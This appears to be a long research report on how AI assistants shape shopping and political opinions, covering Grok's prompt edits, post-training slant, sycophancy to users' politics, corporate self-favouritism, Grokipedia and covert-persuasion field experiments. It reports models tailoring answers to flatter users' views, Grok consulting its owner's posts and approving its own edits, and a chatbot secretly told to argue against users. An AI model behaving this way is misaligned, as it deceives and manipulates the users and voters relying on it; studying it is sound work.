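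People seem to follow up on these recommendations. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked people's conversations with assistants to their later browsing at 20 large online retailers. Among people who had not visited the retailer's site in the previous seven days, visits to the recommended item over the next 24 hours rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, an AI marketing company, and their data cover visits, not purchases. Some shoppers may also have had the product in mind before they asked. A retailer could easily miss the assistant's influence, because 89% of visits after a recommendation carried no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% came through a web search.

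*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited product advice as shoppers see it. In September 2026, the researchers put 117 real questions about physical products to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search from the Netherlands, three times each. Among answers that named a product or brand, 79% of ChatGPT's stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of those from Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product "best" in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. Such language resembles an enthusiastic sales pitch, though no sponsor is known. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that a humanlike manner can increase trust and willingness to buy.

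ChatGPT's product recommendations changed from one request to the next. The researchers measured consistency with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of products two answers share divided by the number of different products they name in total. ChatGPT averaged 0.18 when asked the same question twice, compared with 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If two ChatGPT answers each named five phones, an overlap of 0.18 would mean that they shared one or two. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the method counted different names for the same phone as different products. A favourite brand can still appear in most answers even when the specific products change.

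This inconsistency makes a paid or self-serving bias hard to detect. One answer that recommends a sponsor's phone is not enough to show bias if the next answer recommends a different phone. An auditor would need to ask the same question many times in the product people use. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's interface for software developers, the two sets of answers shared on average only 12% of their source websites.

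The audit did not test whether AI systems favour their developers' own products. In its opening example, Google's AI Overview named an Oppo when asked which phone has the best camera, although Google makes its own phones. A proper test would put many questions to Gemini and ChatGPT about types of product that Google sells, then compare how often each recommends Google's. If Gemini did so much more often, that would suggest favouritism, though a difference in training text could also explain it.

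Self-preference would matter most in voice shopping. In Salvi's neutral chat, shoppers could swipe past the sponsored book to four others, and most did. Someone who asks a speaker to order batteries may hear only one product, and the easiest reply is "yes", so a company that offered its own brand would not need to persuade anyone. Salvi's experiment and the audit both used screens, so neither shows how many voice shoppers would ask for an alternative.

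## How a developer can tilt political answers

A company that can instruct a chatbot to sell a particular book can also instruct it to favour a political party. Alexa's lopsided answers about Trump and Harris seem to have been mistakes, but a developer could deliberately tilt political answers in at least five ways: through the system prompt, post-training, the choice of sources, refusals, and answers that depend on who seems to be asking.

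The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network, X. Musk has publicly complained about particular answers, and xAI has published many of Grok's instructions, so outsiders can compare both with what Grok says.

### Grok's system prompt

Editing the system prompt is the quickest method, since it needs no retraining. A developer can add a sentence about one person or subject, though the model may apply it more widely than the developer meant. Outsiders can read the added sentence if the company publishes its prompts or a user gets the chatbot to repeat them.

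In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone. He said Musk was not involved and the company removed the line once people pointed it out. He also said the incident showed the value of keeping the prompts open.

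In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right, in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025). Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI then promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, check changes more strictly, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*).

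The July changes followed a complaint from Musk. In June, Grok had said that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly" than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

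Days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI apologised and said a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts for 16 hours. Musk said the bot had been "too compliant to user prompts". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathers all probably contributed.

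### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested how the prompt changes affected Grok's political answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. As long as the underlying model stayed the same, any difference in the answers came from the prompts.

By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData. At least 21 answers therefore moved right and about 14 moved left, so the leftward moves offset part of the shift to the right.

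Some individual answers changed completely. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how Grok responded when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to choose under the May prompt, but under the July prompt it said that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

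A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. The Decoder concludes that the slant on X resulted from deliberate editorial choices. The instructions were deliberate, but xAI is unlikely to have wanted a third of the answers to move left. Musk complained on 12 July that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025). A broad instruction such as "be politically incorrect" doesn't specify how the model should answer each question.

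The test measured only Grok's answers, and a changed answer does not show a changed voter.

### Post-training and the text before it

Retraining takes more work than editing a prompt, but it can change how a model responds even when no instruction mentions the subject. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that a model would score as biased only if it favoured a country whatever that country had done. The score is in log-odds:

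log-odds = ln (probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

A score of 0 means no preference. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 before post-training and 2.91 afterwards, which means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training made all three Western models less favourable to China and three of the four Chinese models more favourable.

With only seven models, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger evidence. Qwen was also the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. The results indicate when the slant appeared, but not whether anyone intended it. It could have come from a written policy, or from raters who shared an outlook and favoured answers that fit it.

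Left–right slant in American politics may start earlier in training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined OLMo 3, a model whose training text is public. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all the datasets. The positions in the text correlated with the model's positions at 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after a later stage. This evidence is only correlational and comes from a single family of models, but it fits Musk's complaint about the foundation model. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a model could pick up views on abortion from web pages and views on China from raters.

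Post-training can strongly change a model's political answers, but its effects are hard to control. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. The training answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and named no parties. Each model then shifted in the direction of its training on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday subjects such as holidays and food. The right-leaning training also made the model's answers to prompts about hard-left ideas more extreme, raising their score from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, instead of training on them, moved answers in the same direction but much less.

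A developer who wanted a free-market adviser could therefore end up with a model that also leans right on policing, without intending it. The usual tests would not reveal the change, because the models' scores in mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original. Post-training also leaves no written instruction for an outsider to find. Bladon and Bent could compare versions because the developers had released both, but companies don't release the earlier versions of closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

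### Choosing the sources

An assistant that searches the web can summarise pages accurately and still give a slanted answer if the set of pages is slanted. The developer can choose which sites the search covers and how it ranks them. It can also tell the model which kinds of source to distrust, as xAI did in July 2025. Developers can use these controls to target a single outlet, but they don't control what the remaining sources say. Citations are only partial evidence of this selection, because they show which pages the assistant used but not which ones it ignored.

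Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts on X before answering political questions. It did this when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it looked at polls and then at Musk's posts, and noted that the Democratic candidate's proposed minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". SpaceDaily reports that Grok did not refer to Musk in most of AFP's tests.

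xAI said this happened when people asked Grok what it thought. The model had no opinion of its own but knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for the views of xAI or Musk in order to match them. According to Willison (2025), the company then added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". If xAI's explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to follow its owner, and the slant came from the model's own inference about what it should say.

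### Refusals and answers that fit the user

A refusal can favour one side by withholding an answer that would embarrass it. A developer can block a subject entirely, or the model may refuse a question in one language but answer it in another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Users who get a refusal can't see that someone else got an answer.

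Timoneda's own audit, from September 2026, tested six assistants in 7,500 scripted conversations. The scripted user chatted about a topic for seven turns and revealed an opinion on it, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models judged whether each reply took a position and scored those that did from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). A reply that presented both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

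| Assistant | Refusals on abortion | Average positions across user groups, when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim for neutrality, but their assistants treated liberal and conservative users differently. GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone and leaned towards each user's view, though its answers to strongly conservative users were on average only near the middle. Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of those to everyone else.

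All six assistants moved towards the user's opinion on a low-stakes topic, pineapple on pizza. They all condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser, and most gave every user the same answer on climate change. Grok was the main exception. On a scale where 10 matches the scientific consensus, its answers scored 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing and 6.78 with strong sceptics.

Telling a model the user's political identity can greatly change its answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 divisive survey questions. By default, each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat raised the share only to between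 85% and 93%, partly because it was already high.

A developer could deliberately make an assistant tell each group of users what it wants to hear, since every assistant in Timoneda's audit could place users roughly correctly on a political scale. There is no evidence that any company has written such a policy, and sycophancy from post-training is enough to explain much of the way answers adapt to users' politics. Whether or not the tailoring is deliberate, each user sees only one version, so the difference appears only when someone compares many conversations.

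### How an average hid a change in Grok

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. If refusals count as 5, the neutral midpoint, Grok 3 averages 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averages 4.72, which looks like almost no change.

The answers changed a great deal between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice, and then it did so mostly with liberals. Its answers matched what users seemed to want to hear, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 took positions with conservatives more often than Grok 3 had, and its answers still moved towards their view, averaging 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong ones. Its answers no longer moved towards liberals' views, and with strong liberals they averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, slightly on the restrictive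 side.

Suppose ten people ask an assistant about abortion and it refuses to answer eight of them. It gives a liberal an answer scored 9 and a conservative an answer scored 1. If each refusal counts as 5, the average is also 5, because the two opposite answers cancel out. The next version refuses the same eight people and still gives the conservative a 1, but gives the liberal a 4. The liberal's score has fallen by 5 points, but the average has fallen only to 4.5 because the eight refusals still count as 5.

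The new pattern fits Musk's stated aims, but Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training. The comparison was not part of the audit's preregistered plan, and it relies on a single AI judge and the minority of replies that took a position. Timoneda also accessed Grok 4.3 through xAI's developer interface, which may not use the same system prompt as Grok on X. Nobody can repeat the February test because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

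### The dispute over neutrality

Most audits place most assistants left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models on 20 political role-play scenarios, such as a city declaring itself a sanctuary for immigrants. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), seven models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, too close to zero to rule out chance. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), some other evaluations place Grok among the left-leaning majority, while others rate it as the only right-leaning model.

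How far a model appears to lean depends on where the scale puts the centre. Khetan and Khetan also gave their three AI judges a reply written to be balanced, and it scored 15.5 points to the left. If that reply is taken as the centre, the seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points instead of 25 to 39, and Grok leans right by about 23. One control reply is too little evidence to reset the scale, but it shows that a score of zero is not necessarily neutral.

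A model's apparent political lean also depends on the type of question. Timoneda cites research in which models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a questionnaire affects the answers because models infer from it who is asking. The models usually guessed that the person was a researcher or academic, and 75% of the time they guessed that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer. However, these stated guesses may not reflect what determines the models' answers, and anyone who asks in that way still gets left-leaning answers.

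People also mean different things by neutrality. OpenAI tests for it by writing about 500 questions in five versions with different political slants and grading the answers for bias. Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposite sides and compares how well it argues each. An assistant could pass both tests and still agree with one party more often when asked for its own view. Staying halfway between the parties would be neutral in another sense, but on climate change it would misrepresent the evidence. Refusing to answer avoids taking sides, but it also withholds facts that might favour one side.

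xAI says that Grok is committed to "political neutrality". If the model started out left of centre, the company can describe a push to the right as a correction. That defence is hard to settle on abortion, where there is no agreed right answer. It is much weaker for the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, which protected two people regardless of what the sources said.

### Grokipedia

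In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, as an alternative to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles. Grokipedia is easier to study than chatbot answers because every reader sees the same text. *What did Elon change?* (2025), the first full-scale comparison with Wikipedia, cites early reports that some entries were slanted towards Musk's political views.

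Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For example, Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". For each sentence, software estimated how likely the author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. The biography's lean was the difference between the averages of these two estimates.

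Nine in ten Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with about half of Democratic ones. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the shift followed a simple line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism

Conservatism is scored from voting records, with negative scores for liberals and positive scores for conservatives. A Republican at 0.5 shifts about 0.18 to the right, and a Democrat at −0.5 shifts about 0.05 to the left. Koch and Posztos therefore describe Grokipedia as stretching the political spectrum instead of favouring a party. The slope supports that description, but a politician with a score of zero also shifts right, by 0.067.

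The researchers found no sign of special treatment for Musk's allies. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money, a difference that could be chance. Grok may simply write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The software also can't fully separate taking a side from describing one, and calling DeWine pro-life does some of both.

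Grokipedia's text also reaches people who never visit the site. An analysis from March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*). Wikipedia had about 25 million. A slant in one company's model can therefore enter a competitor's answers, although a citation doesn't show that the answer repeated the slant.

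### Answers that suit the company

A developer may care more about its own reputation, or about laws that would cost it money, than about elections. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured whether models responded more favourably to stories about their own company than to stories about the others, after adjusting for how favourable each model was in general and how bad each story was. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest.

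The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no reliable favouritism. In one of the strongest examples, a user showed DeepSeek's model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model answered no, called the allegation unsubstantiated and noted that OpenAI faced lawsuits over its own use of data. A reasonable person might say the same, so this kind of bias shows up only across many answers.

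Finke and Casper offer three possible causes of this favouritism. A company may have trained its models to protect the company, the training text may happen to include flattering material from employees, or the model may have developed the tendency by itself. They note that Anthropic, in its published principles, tells Claude to be cautious about causing the company reputational harm. That instruction concerns harm from Claude's own actions, but a model could apply it more broadly. The newest models from the four companies showed the least favouritism, either because they are fairer or better at recognising a test.

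Models can also favour the AI industry as a whole. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 models included AI in about three quarters of their top-five recommendations, and usually ranked it first. They also overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for similar jobs. The questions asked for the "best" or "most promising" options, wording that may itself encourage models to mention AI. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to read a post and estimate how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. Some gave a higher probability when the post mentioned their own developer, but the GPT models didn't, and Gemini gave a lower one.

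None of these studies measured whether assistants argue against AI regulation in general. A company could instruct its assistant to mention the drawbacks of regulation, but not the benefits, whenever the subject came up. There is no documented case of a company doing this.

### Material planted by outsiders

People outside the company can also try to influence answers by publishing material where an assistant will find it. They don't control the model, so they can't be sure whether it will use their page or how it will summarise the contents. But a planted page looks like any other source, and its author can remain anonymous.

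Grok once picked up such material by accident. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found viral posts about itself and "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name.

Readers can suggest changes to Grokipedia, and the logs contain real corrections alongside spam and attempts to slant entries politically, DiResta and Robertson report. Grok approves or rejects these suggestions, so an outsider needed only the model's approval to change an entry. In the first months, Grok typically decided within about three minutes. It also increasingly proposed changes itself and approved them without human involvement, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

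A successful edit could then affect the answers of ChatGPT and other assistants, which cite Grokipedia. There is evidence for each step, but DiResta and Robertson don't trace a planted political claim all the way from a suggested edit to another assistant's answer. As of August 2026, Grokipedia had apparently processed no suggestions since 24 April, leaving about 13,000 waiting. That prevents new suggestions from slanting its articles, but it also prevents readers from correcting any that already have.

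## How much persuasion happens in ordinary use

A slanted answer can change someone's opinion only if they receive it. Most experiments on persuasion guaranteed this by paying people to discuss a subject that the researchers had picked. In ordinary use, someone may talk to a chatbot every day about recipes, spreadsheets and a sore knee without once mentioning a tax or a candidate. The effect on all users is therefore the product of two numbers:

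average shift = share of people reached × average shift among those reached

If only one resident in 50 had the tram conversation, its 4-point effect would move the average across all residents by 0.08 points. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from their UK experiments whether people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

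Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla measured both numbers in the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). They built a chatbot with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another assistant could import its notes on their preferences. After participants had used the chatbot for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

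For 1,422 people, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against the person's own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot could raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A supporter of UBI who asked whether AI would replace accountants might get an ordinary answer with a brief doubt about UBI near the end.

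Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The researchers chose a subject on which covert persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about universal basic income, and it fits into many everyday conversations. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to job losses. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

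| | Covert persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Average shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Extra votes in an imaginary referendum | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |

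The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.069 SD. For the referendum, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a "yes" vote and every other answer as a "no". The 1-point gain from covert persuasion could easily be chance, since its range runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot often had no opportunity to mention UBI. After five weeks, it had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in the daily news digest and conversation starters about economic or financial topics. By the end, 60% had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that many people without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

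Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. The researchers therefore also counted the people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. Dividing by it gives the average shift among the people reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The covert effect was roughly a tenth of the open one. Limited reach accounts for a factor of about two, and weaker persuasion among the people reached for a factor of about five. If limited reach were the only cause, the shift per person reached would be close to 0.36, and the average across the whole group would be about 0.18. This calculation assumes that hedged mentions had no influence; if they had some, the shift per person reached was even smaller.

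The models could shift opinion more than they did in ordinary use. In a separate survey experiment with 1,000 people, a single persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option.

One likely reason for the weak effect is that the chatbot wrote so little about UBI. The people it reached had about 2.7 persuasive conversations on average, with 54 words about UBI in each, or roughly 150 words over eight weeks. They read those words while looking for something else. In the open conversation, participants read about 212 words on UBI in one sitting and had to respond to them.

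Fading probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, while in the covert group the last mention of UBI could be weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the average shift was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD among those reached. Among everyone who had given it an opening in the previous seven days, the average shift was 0.059 SD. These groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so the figures only suggest that the effect fades.

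More exposure did not clearly produce more persuasion. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would offer. The third of the group with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out an increase about as large as the average effect.

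In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 SD that week. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, when it could have been chance. A hidden instruction can therefore change opinions if people are already discussing the subject at length.

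### What users noticed

The secret instruction raised suspicion more than it changed opinions about UBI. Compared with people who used the unmodified chatbot, those in the covert group more often felt that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

It is hard to say whether paying customers would leave over a difference that small. Participants in the covert group reported as much trust in the chatbot as everyone else and sent about as many messages. But they were earning money for ten conversations a week, which may have kept them from leaving.

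A company could try to persuade people more forcefully, but this might annoy them. To estimate that risk, Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had started covert conversations and generated new replies to them under the instruction for open persuasion. A reward model scored the covert reply higher than the open one in 67% of pairs. These scores are predictions of users' reactions, but they are consistent with the far stronger suspicion people reported after the open conversation.

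Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a commercial product. The researchers paid people to keep talking, added economic topics to the home page and picked an issue that politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported in some form. The researchers expect smaller effects on a more divisive subject or in a prominent election.

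Other features of the study may have limited persuasion. The researchers wrote a cautious instruction, did not post-train the models to persuade and did not slant the sources the chatbot searched. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and the consent form had told them they might come across persuasive material. A company could also slant answers to the left or right on many subjects at once, which would give it more opportunities to persuade but would also give outsiders more chances to notice.

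### How often people raise politics

Users can raise political topics without a chatbot steering them there. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates how often users bring up politics, based on 250,000 US conversations with Claude in late September. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, from a newsletter about AI and democracy, uses data that Anthropic released for April and May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers the election itself.

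| Conversations | Subject | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, April and May | Politics and public records | 0.5% |
| Claude, late September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Claude, late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Claude, late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| UBI experiment, August and September | The midterm elections | 0.7% |
| Claude, Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | About 10% |
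| Claude, Election Day | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

The difference between 0.5% in spring and 5.75% in September is probably due mostly to different definitions. Anthropic's broad category includes following the news, academic research on policy and dealing with government services. In the spring data, politics ranked 66th among 189 subjects, level with home furnishing.

People ask AI assistants more political questions around elections. Free Systems found that the political share of conversations rose by about 20% in eight states with May primaries, compared with 22 states that voted later. Between late September and Election Day, the share about elections or voting rose roughly tenfold. The UBI experiment ended five weeks before the vote, so it missed the period when an assistant would have had the most opportunities to follow a political instruction.

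In the spring data, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice, while nearly half ended in an explanation. Those explanations may still persuade users, because the chatbots that persuaded people in survey experiments often did so by supplying information.

The share of conversations also differs from the share of people reached. If 0.5% of conversations concern elections and someone has 50 conversations a month, their chance of having at least one about elections is

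1 − 0.995^50 ≈ 22%,

provided that such conversations are equally likely for everyone. In practice they cluster. In the UBI experiment, the chatbot mentioned UBI in 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and members had about 65 conversations each. If the mentions had fallen at random, about 89% of people would have received at least one, but only 60% did. Political questions probably cluster too, among people who already follow politics and whose views are hard to change.

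### Voters who consult chatbots

Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information, mostly to find out about candidates or issues. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Eight percent is about 20 million people, and the final number was probably higher because the survey ended more than two weeks before Election Day.

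NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who used AI to research their ballots and choose candidates. David Rand, who studies political persuasion by chatbots, did the same before a local school board election. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who were more involved in local politics endorsed his reasoning. Rand warned that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view.

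Claude's users mostly asked for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Anthropic reports that they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when they asked about judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know almost nothing about these contests, much like the Americans who asked Dyslexa about two Australian politicians. The people most likely to ask for a recommendation may therefore also be the easiest to influence.

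The quality of the answers is uncertain. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who are collecting such answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy. One of them, Adam Berinsky, still advises voters not to treat AI as a neutral source, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

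Claude conversations are a poor guide to how much persuasion happens across all AI assistants, because most people ask their political questions elsewhere. Evertune, a company that sells data on AI answers, tracked a large panel of users in August 2026. Between 70% and 85% of those who asked about Republicans, Democrats or the midterms used ChatGPT, according to Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*.

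People can also get AI-written political information from search results, without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults said they see these summaries at least sometimes. That is nearly ten times the share who consulted a chatbot about the election, although most of the summaries will have had nothing to do with politics.

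### Personalisation and repeated use

Everyday assistants may remember a user's job and family, and people return to them for months. Either could make them more persuasive than they appear in short experiments built around a single survey conversation.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, separated the effects of memory from those of repeated use. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, and another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. A third group's chatbot started each day with no information about the person.

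Over the five days, how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use. Personalisation made less difference to those ratings, but it affected how people sought advice and how much they disclosed about themselves. Talking to the chatbot also affected how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

Everyone in the study had the conversations, and the researchers randomised only personalisation, so some of the change over five days might come from answering the same questions repeatedly. They designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 SD and could have missed smaller effects of personalisation. They measured attitudes towards AI and advice, but people can feel close to a chatbot without adopting its opinions.

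Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested persuasion directly in *Personalized to Persuade* and found that the plainest assistant was the most persuasive. They told 407 people about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

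The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but explained them to some participants in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. It was warm with some participants, using greetings, praise and emojis. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the assistant less persuasive, and combining them made it no more persuasive than using neither. In every group, most of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

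The tailoring was obvious because the assistant said it would explain things "based on your background". A product that chose a relevant example without saying so might be more persuasive. The experiment still shows that people can abandon an expert recommendation on an unfamiliar subject even when the assistant doesn't tailor its answers to them.

Other results conflict on whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues point out that personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in three of Lin's election experiments. When Lin's team added a comparison group without personalisation in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference. In another study, when GPT-4 had personal information about people, it persuaded them more successfully than human opponents did.

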